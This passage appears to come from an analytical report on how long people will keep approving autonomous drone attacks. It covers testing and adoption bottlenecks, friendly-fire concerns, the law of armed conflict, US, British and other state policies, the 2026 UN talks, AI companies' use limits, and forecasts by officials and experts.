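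Such recordings contain far less civilian traffic than the software would encounter if it searched alone, because pilots fly towards places where they expect military targets. Still, with these recordings, it seems that enough trials for one landscape and one version of the software could be completed in months rather than decades.

Armies also choose how accurate the software must be. US analysts in the comparison described earlier were 84 per cent accurate, so an army that required software only to match them would accept errors in 16 per cent of cases. Fewer than 20 trials without an error would be enough to show that the software met this standard. Whether testing keeps people in control for years therefore depends mostly on who would be harmed by an error, and on how much the army cares about that harm.

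### How slowly armies adopt autonomy

Steckler describes eight bottlenecks that slow the American military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as his example. He draws on his own service and on interviews, including with people who have experience in Ukraine. To illustrate how long the military takes to make even modest changes, he cites the US Army, which began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025.

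He writes about adoption in general. Only some of the eight explain why a person would keep choosing targets once an army has suitable drones. The last column of the table gives a judgement of how strong a reason each one provides.

| Bottleneck | Example from Steckler | Effect on who selects targets |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Telling a destroyed vehicle from a working one | Strong |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Moderate |
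| Bureaucratic processes | A programme due to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025 had delivered hundreds | Weak, because it delays piloted drones too |
| Political obstacles | Google employees protested against Project Maven in 2018 | Moderate |
| Industrial challenges | American makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Weak, for the same reason |
| Testing and evaluation | US law requires field tests under realistic combat conditions | Strong |
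| Integration | Units need training, doctrine and free radio frequencies | Moderate |
| Oversight | Pilots waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire | Strong |

A drone that can choose a target in seconds offers little advantage if a headquarters needs an hour to approve the attack. Steckler reports that crews waited about five minutes for approval in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Crews could fire in self-defence without approval, but nobody has settled whether an autonomous drone could do the same, and the rules of engagement that would answer such questions do not exist yet. Steckler expects people to keep the authority to approve force in the near term, though he thinks a much larger and faster war could change that.

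Slow purchasing delays the arrival of drones with powerful computers, but it gives only limited protection against drones selecting their own targets. Even if procurement takes ten years, an army may then be able to switch target selection from operators to the drones very quickly, by changing the software and the orders. As noted earlier, some weapons already count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

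Armies can also keep a bad idea out of habit. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that an Apache could, and some units left theirs behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the programme until 2025. Steckler, who served in a squadron that won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing, blames a culture that rewards persistence and gives junior leaders few ways to report failure. An army with that culture might be slow to adopt autonomous targeting and just as slow to withdraw it after mistakes.

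Recent cases show that an organisation can buy an airframe or install flight software quickly. They are weaker evidence that it would soon trust the software to decide what to attack. SpektreWorks, an American company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a contract for its LUCAS attack drone in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The head of US special operations forces says those forces are adding autonomy "at every level", according to Defense One. Shield AI, which put its software on the large MQ-20 Avenger drone, claims that armies can field autonomy in months, as Defence Blog's *AI takes control of Avenger drone in live tests* reports, though the company has a commercial interest in that claim.

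Steckler's evidence is also mostly American. CSIS describes Russia as moving incrementally towards autonomous decision-making, with unmanned systems and AI as priorities at every level of policy. In *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, a commentary for War on the Rocks, Goncharuk (2025) claims that Russia and China are already building machines that need neither satellite navigation nor data links, and urges Western armies to follow quickly. Goncharuk is arguing for speed, but he is right that American bureaucracy cannot slow other countries' drone development.

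Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and kept recruiting even as autonomous features became more available, which suggests that operators remain useful for now. Steckler says this is because people still outperform the available autonomous systems. However, soldiers say a pilot needs only about three months to become minimally effective, so training them does not commit Ukraine to using pilots for the next ten years.

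### Commanders' fear of hitting their own troops

Steckler argues that no commander will field equipment that puts their own forces at unacceptable risk, even in a total war. A drone that attacks the wrong lorry deep in enemy territory wastes a munition or kills strangers, but if it attacks its own brigade, the commander loses soldiers and probably the trust of those who remain.

Steckler's clearest example, which he heard from a defence official, is from 2024, when the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen. A warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The delay came when the software might have been most useful, but the incident doesn't show that the captain feared friendly fire in particular.

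Conditions at the front in Ukraine are a more direct reason for caution. According to Steckler, hundreds of drones and jammers operate there at the same time, there is much friendly fire, and friendly radio signals interfere with each other. This fits Sergey Sumlenny's earlier explanation that Ukraine avoided fully automatic strikes because the front was too chaotic.

Military writers treat trust as separate from the technology. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, says that building service members' trust in AI is a different challenge from acquiring the technology. Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at West Point, warns that autonomy without accountability erodes trust, which it calls the foundation of the profession. An article in Small Wars Journal proposes that AI should earn authority over small drones in stages. These writers want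 armies to be careful, and their arguments don't measure what commanders would refuse to use.

The West Point cadets were more willing to follow AI that had been well tested. If commanders react in the same way, a few thousand convincing trials could remove much of their distrust.

Armies also have an old method of preventing friendly fire that doesn't require recognising anyone. US doctrine lets a commander mark free-fire areas, where any weapon may fire without further coordination, and no-fire areas, where weapons normally may not fire. A commander who is sure that an area 60 kilometres behind enemy lines contains no friendly units has little reason to worry that a drone hunting there will hit one. The fear of hitting one's own troops therefore affects where an army will use autonomous drones more than whether it will use them. That fear does not protect civilians in the same area.

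### When an army may accept a less reliable weapon

GovAI expects militaries to field less robust autonomous systems anyway, especially for non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly forces. Under heavy jamming, such systems could reach more of the right targets than piloted drones. In a hypothetical case, jamming lets only 15 of 100 piloted drones reach their targets, all of them correctly chosen. Of 100 autonomous drones, 75 reach a target, but the software picks the wrong object a quarter of the time, so about 56 reach the right target and 19 reach the wrong one.

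| Per 100 drones | Right target hit | Wrong object hit | Nothing hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted, under heavy jamming | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| Autonomous | 56 | 19 | 25 |

The autonomous drones are clearly the better weapon if the 19 wrong objects are wrecks and decoys, even though their error rate is hundreds of times higher than 1 in 1,000. If the objects are buses, only an army that cared very little about civilians would prefer the autonomous drones. The figures are invented, and they favour autonomy by assuming heavy jamming and no fibre-optic drones. Still, in this comparison autonomous drones can be the better weapon even if their software is far less reliable than a person.

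An interceptor above an empty area with no friendly aircraft nearby comes closer to the first case, because there are few harmless objects it could mistake for an attack drone. Its debris can still fall on somebody, though. Steckler accepts that full autonomy can save lives in defensive tasks such as stopping a missile aimed at a city. Roads behind the front are a much worse setting, because military supply lorries share them with civilian ones.

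In wartime, militaries also accept less evidence that a system works before using it. Ukraine cut the time for testing and approving unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Completing 3,000 trials in two weeks would require more than 200 a day. When Steckler asked about the risk of equipment failing at the front, a soldier replied that they did not care: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That approach works less well when the first sign of failure is an attack on a friendly position rather than a crashed drone.

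An army may shorten testing even when its country's survival is not at stake. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered that its weapons testing office lose nearly 74 per cent of its staff and 80 per cent of its budget. Two former directors of the office warned that the cuts could leave the forces with new tools that fail when they matter most.

Steckler thinks a total war would remove political obstacles first and speed up the bureaucracy soon afterwards. Military culture would change more slowly, as it did in Ukraine, where senior leaders at first doubted FPV drones. Shortages of parts, the hardest technical problems and the need to train units would last longer. Even F-16s, which were already proven, took 15 months to reach Ukraine after the United States agreed to their transfer. He expects an army in such a war to use mostly piloted drones, adding cheaper and less capable autonomy where it works.

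### Which limits could last a decade

Limits on the size and speed of onboard models are a reason to expect human control of simpler attacks for a few years at most. GovAI's lower estimate is one year, and a drone hunting radars doesn't need a general-purpose model. The limits could last longer for decisions that depend on context, because nobody can say when a model small enough to run on a drone will also judge surrender or ownership reliably. They could last a decade for those decisions, but GovAI's estimate doesn't establish that.

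Testing could delay autonomy by a decade only if an army insists on very low error rates in identifying civilians and repeats its trials for new landscapes and software. If the army accepts the error rate of a tired analyst, or fights in an area it believes to be empty of civilians, the delay may be only weeks or months.

The best argument that the peacetime American military will keep human operators for another ten years is that it adopts new systems slowly. The Navy ordered its MQ-8C unmanned helicopter urgently in 2012 but did not clear it for operations until 2019, even though that aircraft involved no question of who chooses targets. *Computing on the Fly* allows four to six years just to develop systems that let small teams safely supervise large fleets. But the same argument supports an estimate of perhaps a year or two for Ukraine or Russia, and much less than a decade for the United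 States if it entered a major war.

Fear of friendly fire is likely to last longest near the front. Software cannot tell from an image which side a T-72 belongs to, and the maps and radio signals that could help identify it are vulnerable to the same jamming that cuts off the operator. Commanders there have reasons to still want a person to approve strikes in ten years. A hundred kilometres beyond the front, the law and the presence of civilians on the road may already be the only reasons to require that approval.

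## What law and policy require of human control

Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires a person to approve each strike. The main treaty on choosing targets, the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, predates modern image recognition and does not mention software. Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States and Israel are not, but both accept that its basic rules on protecting civilians bind them as customary law, which comes from what states do because they consider it legally required. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls the framework for AI-driven weapons "contested and incomplete".

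### The rules on choosing a target

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must assume that the person is, and must make a similar assumption about things that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools.

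The Protocol does not specify how high a confidence score must be to remove doubt about a target. In the earlier town example, a drone that attacked every time its detector raised an alarm would almost certainly break the rule, and many errors remained even after an analyst checked the alarms. Where half the vehicles were tanks, the same detector was nearly always right without any check. Whether an army complies with the principle of distinction may therefore depend more on where it uses a detector than on whether a person approves the targets.

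Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a genuine military target is unlawful if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The penalty for mistakes in the earlier scoring formula does not cover this harm, because it applies when the drone hits the wrong object, while proportionality also protects a family whose farmhouse stands next to a real radar. There is no agreed way to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so many lawyers think only a person can make the comparison. A commander can make part of it in advance, for example by forbidding attacks when the camera shows anyone within 100 metres, but the camera will not show people indoors.

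The rule on precautions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is the hardest to meet with a drone that has no radio link, because nobody can call it back.

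The Protocol also forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves. This protection applies if the attacker recognises their condition or should recognise it in the circumstances. An army could argue that its drone could not recognise a white flag, just as a gun crew 20 kilometres away cannot see one. Critics could reply that the army chose to send a drone to attack people at close range without giving it that ability.

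The law forbids commanders to order that there be no survivors. If the reported Ukrainian test of 2024 involved an order to kill even surrendering soldiers, the order was unlawful whether drones or infantry carried it out.

A state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The review also comes long before any particular strike, so it can establish that a drone can be used lawfully but not that a commander will use it that way.

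For the brigade's radar hunt, people can settle much of this before launch, but some of the facts can change afterwards.

| Rule | What people can settle before launch | What can change before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Search area, types of target, minimum confidence score | A bus drives into the search area |
| Proportionality | The radar's military value, places to avoid | The enemy parks the radar beside a house |
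| Precautions | Reconnaissance, choice of weapon, time limit | A new report shows that the attack should stop |
| Protection of those who surrender | A ban on targeting people | The radar's crew raise a white flag |

### Whether each strike needs a human decision

People who think the law requires a human decision for each strike rely mainly on the right-hand column. Verifying a target, weighing harm and calling off an attack depend on the facts at the time, and the Protocol gives these duties to people. On this view, a commander who launches a drone on a three-hour flight cannot carry them out in advance for a vehicle nobody has yet seen.

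The opposing view is that the law governs how attackers behave and what harm they can expect to cause, not how many actions a person takes in each attack. No article of the Protocol requires a person to approve each strike. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual takes the position that the law imposes duties on people rather than on weapons, so a weapon does not have to make legal judgements. A commander can make them when deciding to launch. Militaries have also long used weapons that strike without someone approving each target. Nobody approves a sea mine's explosion under a particular ship, and states have restricted mines rather than requiring approval for each explosion.

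Both sides therefore accept that people must make the legal judgements. They disagree about how early a person can make them and how many strikes one judgement can cover. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which could mean one drone's dive or a mission by 20 drones. But it forbids bombarding a town as though several clearly separate military targets in it were a single target. A commander who marks a whole town as a search area comes close to doing this, although the drones would aim at individual vehicles.

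The word "feasible" also makes the duty depend on equipment and conditions. If a brigade has fibre-optic drones that can reach a target in a town, a lawyer could argue that it must use them, because an operator could keep checking the target until impact. If jamming has cut every radio link and the cable is too short, the rule requires less. The legal case for keeping a person involved is therefore weakest under heavy jamming, when armies also have the most reason to remove that person.

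The second view seems the better reading of the text, but it still limits commanders, who can judge an attack in advance only if they can predict roughly what the drone will do. Recognition software can fail in unfamiliar surroundings, so an officer who sent a drone over new ground without testing its software there could hardly claim to have made an informed judgement about each vehicle it might hit.

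### The American directive

US policy follows the second view. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which do not require a human in the loop. A 2018 US government paper explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. Human judgment here means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

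The directive also requires that operators be trained in what the weapon can and cannot do, and that its controls be understandable to them. The department must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again if machine learning or another change alters how it operates.

Autonomous weapons need a senior review in addition to the ordinary legal one. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. The same officials must approve it again before the forces can field it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need".

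Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review unless they also have an autonomous mode. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment. An interceptor that protects a base under an operator's supervision would normally be exempt. The brigade's loitering munition would need the review if it selected which radar vehicles to attack. Once the officials had approved the munition, the directive would not require anyone to approve its individual attacks.

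Congress has added reporting requirements, but none of them stops the Pentagon from deploying autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any waiver, and about any change to the directive within 30 days. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

President Trump's June memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS. An early December report on the Pentagon's drone reorganisation does not mention one either, so the 2023 text still appears to be the public rule. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes that the update could radically change the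 American approach, and that the memorandum also orders an annual review of the directive.

Other official texts suggest that policy may move toward allowing more autonomy. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. A drone that hunts radars by itself on a commander's orders could meet that standard. The targeting doctrine revised in April says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and says clear ethical guidelines are needed, but does not supply them.

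The Pentagon is also building an organisation to use such systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a four-star command that would bring together the forces' scattered drone programmes and reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces quickly. These drones could still have human operators, as most drones in use today do.

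### Britain, Russia, China, Ukraine and Israel

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the policy Britain's defence ministry published in 2022, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry says this could mean real-time supervision, or control through limits people set on how the system operates. A British commander who restricts a drone to one valley, one hour and one class of target may therefore meet the policy without approving the strike.

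In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition may cover very few weapons. The paper lists five characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon with all five. If a weapon must have all of them to be unacceptable, the ban would not cover a drone with an abort button, or one that cannot be stopped but does not learn during its mission.

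Russia has argued in its papers for the same talks that existing law is sufficient. It accepts that people should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how, and does not see direct control as the only way. This position could allow the V2U, even if it does choose its own targets.

Israel has also argued that existing law is enough, and it refers to appropriate human judgement much as the United States does. The Israeli military says its analysts must examine each suggested target, which is the closest any of the five states' positions comes to requiring human approval of individual targets. However, this rule covers work at headquarters, not a drone already searching an area, and the military can change it.

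Ukraine's official position is that it fields no autonomous weapons, but this describes its current arsenal and does not commit it to keeping them out in the future. Because there is no official definition of autonomy, it is also hard to tell whether a new drone, such as the long-range ones described earlier, contradicts that position.

### The expert text of September 2026

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

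A group of government experts met in Geneva until 4 September to finish a text that could serve as the basis for such a treaty. On the last day, opposition from the United States and Russia left diplomats doubtful that they would reach any agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Reuters). The two delegations then spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by IANS.

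The US and Russian delegations weakened the draft's passage on human control. They had a provision removed that would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack, along with wording that required autonomous weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable" and a requirement to take ethics into account. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* describes the deleted review as covering only "certain" targets, so it may not have applied to every attack.

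Human Rights Watch pointed out that the final text also drops references to the weapons' design and development, and to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators find out why a system chose a target and who was responsible. It also noted that the text now refers only to the law of armed conflict, while earlier wording covered international law in general. This change could matter outside war, for example if police used such weapons, because human rights law governs most policing.

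The text, which is non-binding, still says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot operate within the law of armed conflict. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that states also agreed on the basic elements of a definition. But a government can accept the sentence on human control and still argue that a commander exercises that control by choosing the area, the time and the class of target. The deleted provision would have made that argument harder.

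### The November conference

In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, calling for negotiations on an instrument. The committee can pass a resolution by majority vote, but it cannot oblige states to negotiate. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had voted against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons in December 2024.

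The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on rules to prohibit or limit weapons that kill without human control. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. That is fewer than the 163 that backed the October resolution, but the numbers are not directly comparable because the General Assembly has more members than the convention, and a state can support negotiating "an instrument" without committing to make it binding.

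The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Yeni Safak reported that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so states agreed to "develop" an instrument instead ("elaborate" in other reports). The experts have two years to develop it. They will also recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a mandate to begin drafting (release reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

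If the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, states would still have to adopt and ratify it. The convention's protocols bind only states that accept them, and a new one takes effect six months after the twentieth state accepts it. Its protocols on blinding lasers and unexploded munitions each took about three years to come into force after adoption. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention by majority vote, as states did with anti-personnel landmines, but it would not bind the powers that stayed out.

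### Who blocked a treaty mandate

The accounts agree that military powers resisted binding rules but give different states most of the blame.

*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the block to Russia alone. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026), an agency report, says Russian opposition weakened the outcome, but lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Khaama Press lists the same three countries and credits Reuters, so the two accounts may share some reporting. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and that advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction that week.

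| Account | States it holds responsible |
|---|---|
| Stanciuc | Russia |
| Geo News | United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules; Russia weakened the outcome |
| Los Angeles Times | Activists accuse Russia and the United States; advocates blame mostly Russia |
| Swissinfo, in Ziegler's summary | The United States "among others" |
| Yeni Safak | United States and Russia |
| Swiss foreign ministry | None named |

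The differences partly reflect resistance over both procedure and substance. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, which would explain why people in Geneva blamed Russia most. But the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. Under the consensus rule, any of the three could have blocked a treaty mandate alone, so it is misleading to blame only Russia. It seems unlikely that the talks would have produced a mandate even if Russia had changed its position.

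### What the Red Cross and campaigners want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, regrets the lack of a negotiating mandate. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict all others. It contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path a shooter can predict.

The ICRC's 2021 position would still allow some autonomous weapons to choose targets. These weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, would have to be kept away from civilians, and could operate only for a limited time and over a limited area. People would have to supervise them and be able to step in (a human "on the loop") but would not have to approve each target (a human "in the loop"). A drone hunting radars over empty steppe might qualify if a person could stop it.

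Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants new international law to ensure human control over the use of force. It called the November outcome a "watered-down mandate". Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delaying a binding treaty puts civilians at risk while armies already use the technology. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Both assessments can be right, because states have agreed to draft a text but have accepted no new limits in the meantime.

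### The limits that AI companies set

A company can refuse to supply its models for certain weapons, even where those weapons would be legal. GovAI noted that leading American developers restrict military uses of their models. The best-known test of such a limit was a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. President Trump responded by trying to bar Claude from the whole federal government. Hegseth also tried to have Anthropic declared a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which a foreign adversary could sabotage national security systems. Anthropic sued, but by 1 October an appeals court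 had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The dispute was about the terms on which the government buys AI, so the ruling does not settle how much human control the law of armed conflict requires.

The June memorandum strengthens the government's position against other suppliers. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or modify an AI system the military depends on without prior approval. A supplier that discovered a forbidden use could therefore object or go to court, but could not switch off its model.

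Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons did not cover using its chatbot to propose targets to people. The Washington Post reported that the US military used the chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That is about one every 90 seconds, but the figure does not show how many people checked the targets or for how long.

Developers of large models also can do little about small drones, because an army can train the drones' detectors itself with free software. The limits these developers set on use could matter more if drones came to depend on large models to judge context, but a military could still switch to a less restrictive supplier or a model that anyone can download.

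### Whether any rule requires approval of each attack

No public international rule in force requires states to have a person approve every drone attack. The Additional Protocol contains no such rule, and the Geneva text of September 2026 is non-binding. Published US and British policies allow people to exercise control by deciding where and how to use a weapon. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of many civilian systems but excludes systems used only for military purposes.

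The law can still make approval necessary in a particular attack, depending on the circumstances. If an operator could easily check a vehicle in a crowded street and the software could not reliably tell a tank from a bus, attacking without that check would probably break the rule on precautions. A commander can also order troops not to attack without permission, and they would have to obey, but a new order can quickly replace that one.

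## How long human control is expected to last

No rule in force requires a person to approve each drone attack, so people will keep doing so only as long as armies want them to. Many people expect this to last ten years or more, but no named official, officer, engineer or analyst appears to have given reasons for that estimate. People in these jobs have instead promised that humans will "always" decide, or predicted large changes within about five years.

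The table lists these statements and some older ones by date. The last column gives the decision each speaker seems to have had in mind.

| Who | When | Position | Claim | Decision it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | 2009 | Plan looking ahead to 2047 | People will increasingly be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop" | Approval of each attack |
| Stewart Hatfield | Obama presidency | US Army colonel | "We will always have a man in the loop" | Approval of each attack |
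| British defence ministry | 2017 | Government department | Drones will always be under human control | Not specified |
| Yuri Vizilter | 2018 | Russian AI specialist | The move to fully autonomous drones will come no later than 2035 | The whole mission |
| Scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials | 2023 | As summarised by the Associated Press | The US will have fully autonomous lethal weapons "within the next few years" | Individual target |
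| Robert Brovdi | 2024 or earlier | Ukrainian drone commander | Nobody will need drone pilots in 2025 | Piloting |
| Mykhailo Fedorov | July 2025 | Ukrainian minister | Full autonomy is perhaps a matter of years | The whole mission |
| Maksym Savanevskyi | 2025 | Ukrainian specialist in drone autonomy | Full autonomy by the end of 2026 | The whole mission |
| David Omand | 2026 | Former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ | People will inevitably move "on the loop" | Approval of each attack |
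| Serhii Beskrestnov | June 2026 | Adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry | Strike drones will soon rank targets, select them and decide to attack | Individual target and moment |
| Andrei Bednarsky | August 2026 | Russian drone specialist | Robots will not replace people at the front | Mainly the launch |
| Expert quoted by UNN | September 2026 | Commentator on military technology | The operator will not disappear in the short or medium term | At least the search area |
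| Volodymyr Zelensky | September 2026 | President of Ukraine | AI may start making battlefield decisions in 2027 | Not specified |
| Amy McAuliffe | September 2026 | Weapons specialist, University of Notre Dame | Hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones are plausible within a few years | Individual target |
| David Petraeus | October 2026 | Retired US general and former CIA director | Autonomous systems, and the first networks of them, by 2030 | Which weapon goes to which target |
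| Brad Cooper | Reported October 2026 | Admiral, head of US Central Command | People will "always" decide what to shoot and when | Individual target and moment |
| Ukrainian manufacturers | October 2026 | Makers of reconnaissance drones | In the coming years people will confirm targets that software has found | Individual target |
| Yehor Firsov | November 2026 | Ukrainian soldier and former MP | Wider use in one or two years, a completely different war in three to five | Individual target |

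### Promises that people will always decide

Colonel Hatfield, who worked on the US Army's requirements for unmanned aircraft, said humans would "always" have control. Breaking Defense reported his reason, that service chiefs were still a long way from being comfortable with taking the soldier or marine out of the loop. That explains why human control would last a long time but not why it would be permanent, because the chiefs could grow more comfortable as the software improves. The US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 already accepts that future war may require completely autonomous systems.

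Britain's promise has also weakened. In 2017 its defence ministry promised to keep drones and other remotely controlled weapons under human control, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain's military will ensure drones are always under human control*. By 2022 its policy allowed people to exercise that control through limits set in advance. In 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said that a military must be able to take the human out of the loop when necessary, the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg reports, citing The Guardian. Carns was describing an option, not announcing a policy, but he was openly asking for an exception to the 2017 promise.

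Admiral Cooper has said that people will "always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot" (TechSpot, *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030*, 2026). This goes further than the Pentagon's directive, which calls only for "appropriate" human judgement. But Cooper commands American forces in the Middle East, and neither his successors nor the Pentagon has to keep his promise.

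### Why some expect operators to stay

The expert quoted by UNN expects human operators to remain in the "medium term", but doesn't say how many years that is. He reasons that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres by itself, an error on the way could make it act against its purpose and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He also accepts that a drone may search for and identify its target alone once it has lost contact, so the operator may only choose where it looks.

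The manufacturers who spoke to RBC-Ukraine expect automatic systems to detect and follow targets in set sectors, and an operator to check each target the algorithm has picked before anyone attacks it. This is the clearest recent forecast that people will keep approving individual targets. However, these companies make reconnaissance drones, which need a working link to send back what they find. An attack drone that has lost its link cannot get an operator's confirmation, and the manufacturers don't say what it would do.

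Bednarsky, who has fought on the Russian side, thinks how long humans stay in control depends on their distance from the drone. He told Ukraina.ru, a Russian state outlet, that small front-line drones have weak computers and need little more than a simple cruise control to reach their targets. He therefore expects people to stay at the front to launch them, although boxes that launch drones automatically are starting to appear. Where the operator is far away and the link may fail, he says, people already trust the machine to decide whether to strike.

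Armies can also protect operators by moving them away from the front while still leaving decisions to them. Fedorov told RBC-Ukraine in 2025 that Ukraine first wanted operators to be able to fly front-line drones from any city in the country, because a Russian unit called Rubikon was hunting operators, and that full autonomy would come later. A pilot in Lviv is safer than one in a trench and can make the same decisions as long as the connection holds.

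### Why others expect software to take over

Beskrestnov's forecast applies mainly to Shahed-type drones. According to tportal, Russia makes thousands of them a month and launches them in waves of several hundred. If he is right, many drones could soon be selecting their own targets while pilots still fly most FPV drones. But he gives no date, and the software he describes was in early combat testing when he wrote.

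McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, bases her forecast on how fast both countries are developing and producing drones. She calls a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones "plausible" but says it has not arrived yet. She worries that the advantages of autonomy in battle will displace human decisions about proportionality and civilian harm.

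Firsov told RBC-Ukraine that people will only set the parameters for large numbers of drones and ground robots, which will do the rest by themselves. He added that such methods are only beginning to appear in Ukraine's forces. Zelensky's warning at the United Nations, which RBC-Ukraine reported, was also an argument for ending the war before AI starts making decisions on the battlefield, so he had a reason to stress how close the change was. If he meant the first such decision, it had probably been made already, judging by his government's account of the V2U and the Zaporizhzhia strike.

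Petraeus is as concerned with command systems as with drones. According to TechSpot's description of his view, sensors would send data to a central command system, which would direct weapons with little or no human involvement. A drone in such a network might only steer itself to an assigned target, as many drones do today, but software would have chosen that target. Counting the drones that select their own targets would miss this kind of autonomy. Petraeus also thinks the United States has yet to make some of the institutional changes it needs, so he isn't necessarily predicting that American forces will be the first to have such a network.

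In 2014 Omand chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could safely tell civilians from fighters. He now believes that software can assess whether a target is legitimate and whether civilians would die, within a moral framework that people design and under some human supervision. He cites the speed of modern war and generative AI. Speed makes human approval harder, but it does not make software better at recognising civilians, and GovAI found that large models had not yet shown reliable judgement in varied conditions. His argument therefore gives better grounds for expecting armies to want people on the loop than for expecting the weapons to behave well.

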